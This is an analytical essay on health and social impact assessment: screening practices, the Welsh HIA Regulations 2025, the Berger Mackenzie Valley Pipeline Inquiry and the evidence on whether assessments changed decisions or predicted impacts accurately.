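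If an officer scored the bypass this way, the quieter high street might be worth +3 and the more dangerous walk to school -3, for a total of 0. The bypass would not be assessed further, although it benefits one group by harming another, and HIA exists partly to find such effects. Even a proposal with a score of -3 and no benefits would fall short of the threshold. The officers also recorded comments, which might alert a careful reader, but the score determined what happened next.

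Planning authorities can avoid this kind of judgement by setting a development size above which the developer must consider health effects. According to The Developer's *Just 38% of local plans require health impact assessments. They all should*, an analysis of 344 English local plans in February 2023 found that 101 required an HIA and gave a specific trigger. The triggers ranged from five homes to 500, and the requirements ranged from a short checklist to a full HIA. A builder of 100 homes could therefore face an assessment in one district and none in the next. Any official can apply a threshold consistently, but the number of homes is a poor guide to who will live in them or what stands next door.

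Where screeners rely on judgement, two groups may reach different decisions about the same proposal. Researchers for the Health Development Agency analysed five screening toolkits and interviewed 21 people who had developed or used such toolkits. They found so much variation in design that conclusions from different toolkits "may not be comparable". This finding does not measure how often screeners disagree.

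Researchers could measure the reliability of screening by giving several groups the same proposals and the same toolkit. However, screeners can agree most of the time without being reliable. If two screeners each sent 5% of proposals for a full HIA at random, they would still make the same decision on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). The rate of agreement on proposals that at least one screener sent on would be more informative.

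Another problem arises when authors screen their own proposals. The Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to The Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* (2025) explains that, since 2018, the official leading on a policy has done the first health check on it. The official judges whether the policy would have a significant, moderate or minimal effect on the determinants of health, and whether it would affect some groups more than others. A more senior official reviews the answers. The government calls this step scoping, but it works as screening because only significant impacts lead to a fuller HIA.

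Few policies go on to a fuller HIA. Officials carry out around 40 combined impact assessments a year, most of which include the health check. Over three years they did at least four fuller HIAs, or about one for every 30 combined assessments, though the true number may be higher because officials did not have to publish fuller HIAs. The government estimates that it spends £21,300 a year on the checks and £3,200 a year on fuller HIAs.

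These figures do not show whether officials wrongly passed over any policies. Many policies may affect health only slightly, and some officials may have fixed problems during the check. But an official who wants a policy to go ahead on time has a reason to write "moderate" instead of "significant".

A proposal's authors should take part in screening because they know the proposal best. Douglas wanted them in the workshop partly because they know which changes are feasible. But it is a problem when an author answers the questions alone. The form in the Department of Health's *Health Impact Assessment Tools*, for policymakers in England, had a modest safeguard. Answering no to the screening questions ended the HIA, but the official had to explain each no briefly, and a resident or colleague can dispute an explanation more easily than a tick.

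### Compulsory HIA in Wales

Wales will soon require HIA across much of its public sector. Ministers made *The Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* (Welsh Government, 2025) on 19 November 2025, and the regulations come into force on 6 April 2027. They apply to 56 public bodies, including councils, health boards, fire authorities and the Welsh ministers (Green, Williams and Chaundy, 2026, *Health Impact Assessment (HIA) and the HIA Regulations*). Each body must carry out an HIA when it proposes "a decision of a strategic nature" about how to exercise its functions.

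This test is based on the type of decision, whereas Douglas's first screening question is about the effect on health. A corporate plan will therefore need an HIA even if it would hardly affect anyone's health, while a routine decision that does affect health will not, although the government encourages voluntary assessments. Public bodies also decide for themselves which decisions count as strategic. The Welsh Government's *Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025*, a page of supporting information, gives examples such as major procurement and changes to public services, but no complete list.

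The regulations require a public body to identify the groups that its decision may affect, and to assess the intended effects on their health and any unintended ones it reasonably considers likely. It must also take into account the social, economic, cultural and environmental factors behind health, and differences linked to matters such as income and location. The regulations do not contain a fixed checklist of impacts, but checklists are still part of the usual Welsh process. According to Green and colleagues, a small group of stakeholders normally meets to screen a proposal with one.

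When the Welsh Government consulted on a draft, 76% of the 54 respondents who answered the question agreed with making HIA compulsory for these decisions. But some respondents warned that it could become a "tick-box exercise", in which officials complete the paperwork without letting it influence their decisions. There were also concerns about extra duties and keeping the work proportionate. The government responded partly by removing an explicit duty to consult as part of an HIA, according to its memorandum. It still recommends involving stakeholders where appropriate and proportionate.

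That change makes the duty easier to meet, but it also lets one official do the whole assessment alone, which is how a tick-box exercise usually happens. Public bodies will check the quality of their own HIAs internally. They must publish each HIA and take it into account, and someone with sufficient interest may be able to challenge them in court if they fail to comply. As with NEPA, a body can comply and still go ahead with a harmful plan.

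A shortage of skills would make box-ticking more likely. Most of the toolkits that the Health Development Agency reviewed needed outside support, usually a facilitator, and it was unclear whether the organisations lacked skills, confidence or time. Wales is better prepared than most places. It has had a national HIA support unit since 2004, and Public Health Wales' *Health Impact Assessment (Wales) Regulations 2025* (2026), a guide for the bodies covered by the regulations, came out in February 2026. But the unit estimates that Welsh organisations carry out only about ten standard HIAs a year, not counting any it does not hear about. If each of the 56 bodies made two strategic decisions a year, together they would need 112 HIAs a year.

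Voluntary HIA has its own weaknesses. When the Health Development Agency commissioned an evaluation of completed HIAs, none of the respondents had been involved in screening for them, and one reason they gave was that nobody had required it. The Welsh Government also describes HIA use before the regulations as patchy. In Scotland, HIA is not a statutory requirement, according to the Glasgow Centre for Population Health. The combined assessment that Mitchell and Douglas piloted there never became routine in government outside the health directorates, despite good reviews. By 2021, Scottish Government policies were subject to seven other kinds of impact assessment, none of which covered health.

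The Welsh duty has no grace period, so a strategic decision made on or after 6 April 2027 will probably need an HIA even if work on it began earlier. Since public bodies must publish their HIAs, researchers will be able to check whether officials did more than fill in a form. Decisions that a body judged not to be strategic will be harder to study, because the regulations do not require the body to publish anything about them.

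## Inquiry led by the people affected

In a screening workshop, residents may spend a few hours on a list that somebody else wrote. In a fuller participatory assessment, they help to decide what the assessor studies, explain how a change would affect them and comment on what the evidence means. Vanclay and colleagues describe SIA as including this kind of engagement, but also identifying and managing social issues. An assessor who only holds public meetings and writes up the comments has not yet assessed the impacts.

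### How a participatory assessment works

For the bypass near the school, the assessor would first find out who is affected, starting with people who live along the route or send their children to the school. The assessor can ask them who else uses the roads and paths, then ask those people the same question, until the same names keep coming up. Comparing the list with the school roll and the census then shows who is still missing, such as families who speak little English or people who work nights.

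Next, the assessor asks what these people value about the place. Asking "How do your children get to school?" reveals more about the impacts than asking "Do you support the bypass?", which produces something like a vote. Most assessors do this through conversation. Den Broeder, Uiters and colleagues (2017), in *Community participation in Health Impact Assessment*, reviewed 43 papers on HIA and found focus groups in 14, interviews in 11 and broad community meetings in 10. In 2000, assessors of a proposed sports centre in Parr, in north-west England, found that interviews with two or more people tended to work best because they left more room for compromise and other points of view.

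The assessor then traces the impact pathways with residents. Suppose parents say they would stop letting their children walk. The assessor might assume they are worried about lorries, but they may be thinking of one unlit corner where drivers already speed. A street lamp and a crossing might make that corner safer, but an underpass 200 metres away would not.

Assessors also need to check what residents say against other evidence. If a parent claims that half the pupils use a footpath, someone can count them for a week. A lower count does not prove the parent wrong, since it may have rained all week, but it gives the assessor a reason to ask again. Den Broeder and colleagues report that assessors in a small town on the US–Mexico border, where data on the water and sanitation system were missing, combined public meetings, interviews with key people, a survey, focus groups and individual discussions.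 Residents can also help interpret the results. In a Welsh neighbourhood due for renewal, they explained how much people's sense of belonging depended on family and community ties, which helped the assessors understand why residents were worried about changes to the area.

Finally, the assessor, the residents and the council need to agree on what to monitor, who will measure it and what will happen if the results are bad. They need to settle the response in advance so that monitoring leads to action instead of only documenting the harm. For example, the council might promise a new crossing within one school term if the share of pupils who walk falls below 50%.

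### The Berger Inquiry

The best-known participatory assessment took place in northern Canada between 1974 and 1977. Two groups of companies, Canadian Arctic Gas Pipeline and Foothills Pipe Lines, wanted to pipe natural gas south along the Mackenzie River valley. Arctic Gas also planned to bring gas from Alaska across the northern Yukon. Its project would have needed 6,000 construction workers in the far north, another 1,200 to build gas plants and gathering systems, and some 600 river and stream crossings. The pipeline would have run through the homelands of the Dene, Inuit and Métis, the region's Indigenous peoples.

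#### Why the government asked, and what it asked

The Canadian government set up the inquiry even though it supported the pipeline and an inquiry could only delay it. Loo's *The Origins and Legacy of the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry* attributes the decision mainly to growing resistance from Indigenous and environmental groups. In 1973, sixteen Dene chiefs argued in court that their treaties had never surrendered the land, and a judge ruled in their favour. The National Energy Board, which had to approve any pipeline, regarded land claims and social impacts as outside its jurisdiction. Officials in the department responsible for northern lands did not want the board to expand into these subjects, and a separate inquiry let them protect their own jurisdiction.

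On 21 March 1974, the government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge who had previously argued for Indigenous land rights as a lawyer, to recommend terms and conditions for a pipeline in view of its social, environmental and economic impact on the region. Formally, he was asked how to build the pipeline, not whether to build it. But the order also let him summon witnesses, demand documents, hold hearings wherever he liked and choose his own procedures. Government guidelines from 1972 widened his task by requiring him to assume that an oil pipeline would follow the gas pipeline and to consider their cumulative impact.

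#### How the hearings worked

Berger began with hearings on the scope and procedures of the inquiry itself, so the companies, Indigenous organisations and environmental groups could all argue about what he should study before he studied it. He then held two kinds of hearing side by side:

| | Formal hearings | Community hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Mainly Yellowknife, the territorial capital | All 35 communities in the region |
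| Witnesses | About 300 experts | Almost 1,000 residents |
| Questioning | Cross-examination by the other participants | No hostile cross-examination |
| Language | Mostly technical evidence, under formal rules | Residents' own languages, with interpreters |
| Transcript | 32,353 pages | 8,438 pages |

The community hearings made the inquiry famous, but the formal hearings produced almost four times as many pages. Residents' evidence supplemented the experts' evidence. Berger also held hearings in ten southern cities.

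The inquiry gave participants money to prepare. According to Abele, in *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry into the Construction*, this money was especially important to the Indigenous organisations, none of which was more than a few years old. They used it to send fieldworkers to each community several times, which was expensive because most communities could be reached only by boat or aircraft. Participants also hired their own economists and scientists. Without such help, villages would have had to respond to the companies' engineers and lawyers using only what residents already knew about pipelines.

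The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation covered the hearings on the radio in Indigenous languages, so people in one village could hear what people in another had said. This helped residents understand the project and respond to it. However, the thousand or so witnesses were not all independent observers, because many had talked to the same fieldworkers and listened to the same broadcasts.

#### What the inquiry found out about food

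One of the main arguments for the pipeline was that the Indigenous economy was dying and people therefore needed industrial jobs. A survey by Gemini North seemed to support this. It valued the food that people in Fort Franklin, a Dene village on Great Bear Lake, got from the land at about $42,000 for 1972. In *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland*, the first volume of the inquiry's report, Berger (1977) compared this with Rushforth's estimate of $223,000 to $261,000 for 1974–75.

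The two figures come from different years and measure different things. Gemini North used the local exchange value of the food, while Rushforth used the cost of replacing it. Berger thought replacement value was the right measure, and it seems more relevant to a family that would have to buy groceries if it stopped hunting. Rushforth estimated that the villagers still got 25–40% of their food from the land.

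Residents' evidence supported this. The chief of Fort Franklin described the lake as a deep freeze for the village, and his 15-year-old son showed Berger on a map where he and his father had travelled to hunt. Older villagers had identified the same places as important traditional territory. The son's account is better evidence than a general statement that the land matters, because he could easily have got the places wrong if the family no longer used them.

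Gemini North had made another mistake, which the anthropologist Michael Asch pointed out. It compared the value of food from the land with the income of everyone in a community, including white residents, who mostly had well-paid jobs and did not hunt for a living. This made a large difference in Fort Simpson, a town on the highway, but less in the isolated village of Wrigley:

| | Wrigley | Fort Simpson |
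|---|---|---|
| All residents | 200 | 1,200 |
| Indigenous residents | About 160 | About 650 |
| Gemini North's value for food from the land | $24,130 | $92,364 |
| Share of the whole community's income | 19% | 5% |
| Value per Indigenous resident | About $150 | About $140 |

(The population of 160 follows from Berger's statement that Fort Simpson had about four times as many Indigenous residents as Wrigley.) By Gemini North's measure, people in Fort Simpson had almost given up living off the land, but Fort Simpson and Wrigley were nearly the same when compared per Indigenous resident.

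However, Indigenous residents of Fort Simpson told Berger that the highway had brought many changes since it reached the town and had weakened their social and economic life. Berger concluded that they probably depended less on the land by then than at the time of the survey. An expert had already corrected the survey, but without the residents' testimony, that analysis might have left a wrong impression of how much they still depended on the land.

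A checklist would probably not have exposed any of this. For instance, the 1994 SIA matrix has an entry for employment and income, and an assessor could have filled it in with Gemini North's figures, even though the problem was what those figures measured and whom they included.

The inquiry also weakened the case that the pipeline would provide jobs. Contractors and unions made clear that Indigenous northerners would get mostly unskilled or semi-skilled work, and only about 250 people would be needed to run the finished pipeline, most of them specialists from the south. Berger also traced an impact pathway by which the project could create unemployment as well as jobs. If industrial development made hunting, fishing and trapping less viable, people who had supported themselves that way would have to look for paid work, and those who could not find it or did not want it would become unemployed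 and depend on welfare.

#### The recommendations and what followed

Berger made two main recommendations in 1977. The first was never to build a pipeline across the northern Yukon, chiefly because it would threaten the calving grounds of a caribou herd of 110,000 or more. The second was to postpone a pipeline along the Mackenzie Valley for ten years, so that governments could settle Indigenous land claims and set up the institutions a settlement would require. Berger thought a pipeline in the valley was environmentally feasible under strict conditions. His reasons for waiting were social and political, as he expected immediate construction to have "devastating" effects on Indigenous communities.

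Neither a pipeline across the northern Yukon nor the Mackenzie Valley gas pipeline was ever built, but the inquiry may deserve less credit for this than it usually gets. The National Energy Board also recommended against the Mackenzie Valley route, largely for technical reasons, and Abele doubts that Berger's reasoning or recommendations stopped the project. Changes in the energy market had made it unattractive by the end of the 1970s, and the inquiry may have helped by delaying a decision until then. Because the pipeline was never built, nobody can check whether Berger's social forecast was right.

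In 1981, the government approved an oil pipeline from Norman Wells, in the Mackenzie Valley, to Alberta. It crossed Dene territory, and Loo notes that the authorities did not apply the same standards of participation or observe the ten-year delay. The inquiry had a more lasting influence on procedure, as later environmental assessments in Canada adopted its practices of funding participants, providing interpreters and holding hearings in the communities.

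Three land claim settlements in the region followed between 1984 and 1993. When companies revived the idea of a Mackenzie gas pipeline in the 2000s, an Indigenous-owned group held a one-third share, and the leaders of some groups that had opposed the pipeline in the 1970s now supported it, though some Indigenous people still opposed it. The National Energy Board approved the project in 2010, but falling gas prices and cheaper supplies elsewhere led to its cancellation in 2017. The leaders' shift fits Berger's view that many people had objected to building a pipeline before a settlement, rather than to any pipeline. An official who recorded only "opposed" in the 1970s would have missed that condition.

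### Participation as a core value of HIA

The Gothenburg paper of 1999 justified participation in HIA on democratic grounds. It held that people have a right to take part in forming, carrying out and evaluating policies that affect their lives, both directly and through the politicians they elect. On this view, a company planning a pipeline should give the people along the route a say even if they tell the assessor nothing new.

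Den Broeder and colleagues found that authors often cite the paper to justify participation, and that almost all of them treat participation as a regular or core part of HIA. These authors gave three main reasons for involving communities: to obtain local knowledge, to put democratic values into practice and to empower people, especially disadvantaged groups. These reasons can require different methods. Eight well-chosen interviews may be enough to learn how people use a footpath, but they would give few people a say. An open meeting gives everyone a chance to speak, but a shy person with important information may stay silent.

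In the late 1990s, assessors carrying out health impact assessments (HIAs) on Merseyside, in north-west England, had residents identify the impacts and help decide which mattered most. They argued that residents' perceptions were as valid as technical data. But by 2000, the assessors of the Parr sports centre were criticising earlier HIAs in the same series for relying too much on opinion and too little on fact. Between 2000 and 2002, organisers of rapid HIAs in London brought together about 40 people at a time, but a core team had usually chosen the invitees and the main topics beforehand.

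A 2005 review of these and other British HIAs concluded that assessors used communities largely as a source of information and should stop presenting HIA as a way to empower people. The reviewers had picked cases where they expected more participation than usual, so typical HIAs probably involved even less. They found one good example, the assessment of a proposed airport at Finningley, near Doncaster. The assessors had four months and started when the developer first applied for planning permission. Residents pointed out that the airport would need a new road, which later became part of the plan.

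Den Broeder and colleagues were more optimistic in 2017, but the evidence they found was thin. Only one of the 43 papers they reviewed explicitly defined participation. The number of residents involved ranged from two to more than 450, and only four papers gave exact figures. Where papers claimed that a community had been empowered, the evidence was mostly participants' remarks or descriptions of what residents did next. Hardly any examined whether participation had changed a decision. One expert whom den Broeder and colleagues consulted also suspected that successful cases were more likely to be published.

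Den Broeder and colleagues concluded that participation seems to improve local knowledge, but that a single HIA is unlikely to empower anyone without other support. They also reported finding no case where lay and expert knowledge clashed. This seems inconsistent with one of their examples, in which the organisers split a steering group in two because the differences between how residents and professionals thought had become counterproductive.

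### Where participation falls short

#### Cost and time

Berger's inquiry took more than two years of hearings and preparation. Few councils could hold a similar inquiry for a bypass, and governments soon allowed less time even for pipelines. The Northern Pipeline Agency's *Forgotten Land, Forgotten People* (1980) reported on hearings for the Alaska Highway gas pipeline, which lasted three weeks in northeast British Columbia.

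Large populations are also hard to consult. In 2000, the assessors of Edinburgh's transport strategy decided that they had too little time, and the strategy affected too many people, for meaningful public consultation, so they ranked the impacts themselves. For the city's housing strategy, assessors held focus groups with existing community groups because they lacked the resources to form new ones, but they worried that the results were unrepresentative.

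#### Who turns up

People with strong views are more likely to come to a meeting. Suppose 100 of a town's 1,000 adults strongly oppose the bypass, and 30% of them attend, compared with 2% of the other 900. The meeting will have 30 strong opponents and 18 other people, so strong opponents will make up 63% of the meeting but only 10% of the town's adults.

The meeting could still be very useful for discovering impacts, because one person is enough to tell the assessor about a footpath. But it is a poor way to find out how many people use the path or care about it, which requires a count or a survey of a random sample. Some criticism of participation arises because assessors use a meeting to answer both kinds of question.

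Assessors may also differ from the people they consult. *Community Participation in Health Impact Assessments*, Human Impact Partners' evaluation of practice in the United States, found that 70% of the assessment team members who responded were white, while 53% of the community respondents were people of colour. This difference is a reason to have residents check the assessors' interpretation, though it does not show that the teams misunderstood anyone.

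#### Who speaks for a community

Berger faced rival claims to represent the north. Indigenous organisations, which said they spoke for Indigenous people, opposed a pipeline without a land settlement. The Territorial Council supported the pipeline and claimed to speak for everybody. Berger visited every community to let people speak for themselves. He heard much the same in the villages as he had from Indigenous leaders, which gave him good grounds for rejecting the allegation that the leaders were out of step with their own people.

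Abele writes that most of the long-term non-Indigenous residents were sidelined during the inquiry, and that many northerners regretted the division it brought. Berger had decided to pay special attention to Indigenous people because he expected the pipeline to affect them most. That choice was defensible, but he would have had to make it however many hearings he held. An assessor still has to decide how much weight to give a small group that would suffer badly and a larger one that would benefit a little.

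#### Consultation without influence

Residents can take part fully in an assessment without changing anything. In 2000, Cambridgeshire Health Authority assessed plans to redevelop a disused air base at Alconbury. Residents worried that the site might be used for air freight, but the assessors declined to investigate because the developers said the application did not include flying. The assessors also accepted the Environment Agency's view that the developer's proposals on flooding were adequate. They may have been right on both points, but they relied on official bodies and the developer to answer the questions residents had raised.

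Participation can itself do harm. Den Broeder and colleagues describe an HIA of a waste incinerator in which the planning process left little room to deal with residents' concerns. The residents, who already felt powerless, became angry and suspicious. The book chapter *Community participation in Health Impact Assessment* warns that badly run participation with no visible results may lead to consultation fatigue, which would make it harder for the next assessor to get people to take part.

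One response is to give people the power to refuse. Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent, included in the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a developer must seek an Indigenous community's agreement before starting work on its land. The developer may not coerce the community, must explain the plans in a form it can understand, and must not retaliate if it refuses. This gives the community much more power than a witness has at a hearing. However, Vanclay and colleagues say that the principle's implementation often remains flawed, and its legal force varies between countries.

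#### What residents cannot know

Some harms are too slow or too rare for anyone to notice locally. If a cancer normally affects 50 in every 100,000 people a year, and a factory near a town of 4,000 raises the risk by 20%, the town would have 24 cases over ten years instead of 20. Chance alone often moves a total of 20 up or down by four or five, so neither the residents nor the local doctor could tell that anything was wrong. Researchers could detect the effect only by combining data from many such towns, or through toxicology.

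The assessors of a plan to burn chopped tyres in a cement kiln at Rugby, in the English Midlands, therefore held public forums and small meetings with residents, but also reviewed the scientific literature and talked to environmental experts. Berger likewise needed engineers to explain that chilled gas in a buried pipe could freeze the surrounding ground, which might then heave and damage the pipe. Residents could not have learned this from living on the land, because none of them had lived with a refrigerated pipeline.

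A list is most useful for harms that residents may not mention. If it includes air pollution, the assessor has to look up what burning tyres releases even if no resident raises the issue. A list of population groups, like the one in Douglas's screening workshop, can also help the assessor notice who has not turned up, although someone still has to find them. Residents also don't have to spend time identifying well-known effects such as road noise. But a list does not determine who speaks for a community or make a council act on what it hears.

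Vanclay and colleagues advise against starting an SIA with a checklist, yet even the Berger Inquiry started with something close to one. Its terms of reference required Berger to consider proposals for meeting the specific environmental and social concerns in the 1972 guidelines, which the government had written before the hearings began. He could still study other subjects, and he had the money, time and legal powers to do so.

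## Evidence that assessments predicted impacts and changed decisions

Unlike the Mackenzie Valley gas pipeline, many projects go ahead after an assessment. Researchers can then check whether the assessment influenced the decision, whether its predictions came true, and whether assessors who asked the people affected open-ended questions did better than those who worked from a list.

An assessment can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. Suppose the assessor of the bypass predicts that 40 more children will go to school by car, the council responds by building an underpass, and only five more children go by car. The assessment changed the decision for the better, but an auditor who only compared the forecast with the outcome would count an error. Another assessment might get every number right but have no effect on the decision because no councillor reads it.

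### Four grades of influence

Most evaluators have studied whether assessments influenced decisions, partly because they can interview people soon after a decision instead of waiting years for its effects. Several used a scale that Wismar, Blau and Ernst set out in a 2007 chapter of *The Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessment*. The scale combines two yes-or-no questions: whether decision-makers modified their decision in line with health, equity or the community's concerns, and whether they adequately acknowledged those concerns.

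| Grade | Decision modified | Concerns acknowledged | How this might look for the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | Yes | The council adds an underpass because of the assessment |
| General | No | Yes | The council keeps its design but explains why, and its engineers learn to think about children who walk |
| Opportunistic | Yes | No | The council had already chosen an underpass and wanted an assessment that supported it |
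| None | No | No | The council ignores the report |

The scale does not measure whether anyone's health improved. Wismar and colleagues left this out deliberately because health effects can take years to appear, people move in and out of an area in the meantime, and other causes are hard to rule out. They also accepted that decision-makers may understand a plan's health consequences and still give more weight to something else.

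They applied the scale to 17 European cases: nine HIAs, three other assessments that covered health, and five projects that used only elements of HIA. Almost all had some effect, though none stopped a project. In London, an HIA of the King's Cross redevelopment led to a decision not to allow round-the-clock construction. In Finland, planners of a residential area kept the school playgrounds even though this raised the cost. An HIA of a Lithuanian seaport achieved little beyond extra noise protection, and a Hungarian team finished its HIA of a law on access for disabled people a year after the law took effect.

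These cases show that HIA can work, which is what the researchers set out to establish, but they do not show how often it works. The research teams were told to choose cases with some potential for effectiveness, and they interviewed only three to six people per case. Wismar and colleagues warned against generalising from the results.

### How often HIAs changed a decision

Haigh, Baum and colleagues (2013), in *The effectiveness of health impact assessment in influencing decision-making*, tried to avoid this problem by looking for every HIA carried out in Australia and New Zealand between 2005 and 2009. They approached the practitioners behind 55 HIAs and obtained completed questionnaires for 48. They then graded each HIA by the highest level it had reached:

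- Direct: 31 (65%)
- General: 11 (23%)
- Opportunistic: 3 (6%)
- None: 3 (6%)

The researchers also chose 11 HIAs for case studies and interviewed 33 people about them, though they could not complete two of the case studies. Nobody reported that an HIA had led anyone to revoke or postpone a decision.

The 65% is less impressive than it looks, because an HIA counted as direct if decision-makers carried out at least one of its recommendations, even if they ignored all the others. Putting up a road sign would count as much as moving the road. The people who answered the questionnaire had also designed and carried out the HIAs, so they were in effect assessing their own work.

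Their answers do not fit the grades very well either. Ten of 43 respondents thought decision-makers would have made the same changes without the HIA, which is roughly what "opportunistic" means, but the researchers put only three HIAs in that grade. If all ten respondents' HIAs were among the 31 graded direct but belonged under opportunistic, the direct share would fall from 65% to 44%. One respondent whose HIA got the lowest grade said officials had buried it, but also that it had made people think more about equity. Haigh and colleagues found the grades hard to apply because different parts of one HIA often belonged in different grades.

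They acknowledged that they had relied on participants' perceptions and memories, and thought that their sample favoured "the winners", since people may be less likely to finish or report an HIA that is going badly. Even so, they concluded that they had clearly demonstrated HIA's effectiveness. Their data support only the weaker conclusion that most practitioners who completed an HIA and answered the questionnaire believed it had made a difference.

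In *Effectiveness of Health Impact Assessments*, Dannenberg (2016) brought together five evaluations, including the European and Australasian ones, that covered about 200 HIAs. Dannenberg had worked on two of the five. All five groups of evaluators found HIAs that had influenced decisions, but none had a representative sample. HIAs rarely led to a project being cancelled. Dannenberg mentions two American exceptions, a plan to restrict rental housing vouchers and a solid waste facility, but the HIA was only one contributor to each outcome.

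One of the five evaluations relied much less than the other four on what participants said. Rhodus and colleagues, working for the US Environmental Protection Agency, reviewed 81 American HIAs and searched the internet for public evidence of what had happened next. They found enough evidence to grade 50, and graded 30 as direct, which is 60% of those graded and 37% of all 81.

*An Evaluation of Health Impact Assessments in the United States, 2011–2014* (Bourcier, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2015) studied 23 HIAs through interviews with 166 people, including 47 decision-makers such as elected officials and senior agency staff. For 11 of the HIAs, decision-makers said that their decisions would have been markedly different without the assessment. Decision-makers are better placed than assessors to know this, but they may also want to appear to listen to evidence. The evaluators included some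 HIAs because experts considered them at least partly successful, and the leader of each HIA helped choose the interviewees.

| Evaluation | HIAs | Main evidence | Share that changed the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haigh and colleagues | 48 | Accounts by the HIAs' own practitioners | 65% |
| Rhodus and colleagues | 81 | Public documents | 37%, or 60% of those with a known result |
| Bourcier and colleagues | 23 | Interviews with decision-makers, practitioners and residents | 48% |

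The lowest figure comes from the evaluators who relied least on participants' accounts. That may mean that participants exaggerate, but Rhodus and colleagues would also have missed any change that wasn't documented online. The two American samples share ten HIAs, so they are not independent. HIAs probably change the details of a fair number of decisions, but it would be unwise to estimate how many.

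Participants also described less direct benefits. In 17 of Bourcier and colleagues' 23 cases, the HIA had created or strengthened working relationships, for example between a health department and a planning department. In nine, it had given residents a stronger voice. These benefits may outlast the decision, but the evidence for them depends even more on participants' opinions because there is seldom a document to check them against.

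Showing that people ended up better off is harder still. Health Impact Project's *Do Health Impact Assessments Help Promote Equity Over the Long Term?* (2020) examined whether changes in jobs, housing and access to healthy food followed 62 American HIAs, and found only a minimal association. The organisation is a major funder of HIAs, so it had no obvious reason to play down their benefits. But it had relevant public statistics for only 14 of the 62. It also surveyed 287 residents in three places, then abandoned further surveys because they took too many resources.

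This result means that we cannot infer from the 65% or the 48% that people's lives improved to match. It does not show that the HIAs were useless, however. One of them was about bus routes in Columbia, Missouri, and better bus service could help some people get to work without visibly changing the unemployment rate, which depends on much else.

### Whether predictions came true

An auditor can check a prediction only if it was specific enough to be proved wrong and someone took measurements after the project opened. Often at least one of these conditions is not met.

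Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, looked at 865 predictions for 28 British projects. Using site visits, interviews and documents, they could check only 488 of the predictions. They judged 383 of these (79%) accurate or nearly accurate and the other 105 inaccurate.

The 79% leaves out the 377 predictions that could not be checked. The share for the whole set could be anywhere from 44%, if none of those came true, to 88%, if all of them did. There is no particular reason to expect the uncheckable predictions to be as good as the others, because an assessor who is unsure of a forecast may well word it more loosely, which makes it harder to check.

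An American audit from the 1980s checked 239 impact forecasts from 29 environmental impact statements. Relatively few of the forecasts were wrong, but only 30% were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many passed mainly because they were vague. For instance, a forecast that "traffic near the school may increase" would pass whether traffic rose by 2% or by 200%.

Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* reports a worse result from Australia, where R.C. Buckley's 1991 review of environmental impact statements found the predictions less than 50% accurate. That figure could mean that fewer than half of the predictions came true or that the typical prediction was a long way off, so comparing it with the British figure is risky. The article also quotes Joanne Treweek's complaint that a lack of monitoring has held back better methods of prediction.

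Predictions can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the assessor. If an assessor forecasts that a playground will stay quiet behind a noise barrier and the developer never builds the barrier, the forecast will be wrong even if the calculations were correct. *Environmental auditing*, a study of artificial waterways in Western Australia, therefore kept the accuracy of predictions separate from whether the developers had complied with their permit conditions.

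There is little other evidence. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, mentions only a handful of studies that have tried to verify predictions. These audits also concern environmental assessments. For HIA, Dannenberg and Bourcier et al. both note that researchers rarely evaluate outcomes. Social predictions may be even harder to check, since many social impacts are difficult to measure directly.

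#### Accuracy and omission

Even a perfect audit of predictions would not settle the argument about checklists. The main worry is that a fixed list leaves out impacts, and an auditor who starts with a report's predictions will not find impacts that the report never mentioned.

The British figures measure the share of predicted impacts that occurred. Suppose the assessor of the bypass predicts ten impacts and nine of them occur. The auditor will report an accuracy of 90%. But if the road also has six effects that nobody predicted, such as the loss of the footpath, the assessor foresaw only nine of the 15 impacts that occurred, or 60%. An assessor with a short list of familiar impacts could easily get a high accuracy figure and still miss many of the impacts that occur.

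The American audit also looked for impacts that nobody had anticipated, and it found even fewer of these than inaccurate forecasts. This is the closest thing to a measurement of omission, but it is only weak evidence against the critics of lists. The results depended on the quality of the data available afterward, and agencies probably keep better records of the things they expected to matter. An auditor using those records would have had little chance of discovering, say, that a reservoir had flooded the plants that local healers used. The audit also did not compare statements that relied on checklists with statements that did not.

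### Whether open inquiry did better than lists

There seems to be no controlled comparison of open and list-based assessment. In a few studies, researchers have compared different amounts of participation or asked people what participation contributed. Those studies don't substitute for such a comparison, because an assessor can involve residents and use a list at the same time, as Douglas did in the Scottish screening workshops.

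The nearest thing to a comparison is in Human Impact Partners' evaluation of American HIAs. Respondents rated participation in their HIA from 1 (the team only informed residents) to 5 (residents had the final say) and reported how much the HIA had changed the decision. In a statistical model of answers from 60 respondents, covering 41 HIAs, each step up the participation scale multiplied the odds of a changed decision by 0.99, which is practically no effect. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 2.15, so the data are compatible with each step halving or doubling the odds.

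In the same evaluation's model, changed decisions were strongly associated with what the evaluators called civic agency, meaning roughly that residents took action, gained skills and had more contact with decision-makers. A one-quartile increase on this measure was associated with about four times the odds of a changed decision. The model does not show that higher levels of participation went with greater odds of influencing the decision, although the executive summary states this.

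That means the claim about participation might still be partly right. If participation works by giving residents skills and contacts, its benefit won't appear in a model that holds those constant. The evaluators could have tested this by running the model again without civic agency. A less favorable explanation is that respondents who were pleased with their HIA may have rated it highly on everything, since the evaluators relied solely on respondents' opinions to measure both the cause and the effect.

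Haigh, Harris and colleagues (2015) returned to the Australian and New Zealand HIAs in *What makes health impact assessments successful?* and sorted the features that seemed to have helped into essential and non-essential. They classed a structured series of steps, flexibility and the use of evidence as essential, and community involvement as non-essential but able to increase an HIA's influence. In one case, residents' views changed decision-makers' minds about where to put a health service and made it easier to justify departing from standard practice.

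This evidence does not clearly support either side of the argument about lists. Participants liked the fixed steps because they gave meetings a clear purpose and let people see progress, which is also part of the appeal of a checklist. But participants valued being able to change course too. One team realised after scoping that it was too late to influence a strategy, so it turned to how the strategy would be carried out. Participants generally thought it better to start early, but some late HIAs still affected how a proposal was implemented. These are again perceptions, mostly from people whose HIAs had gone reasonably well.

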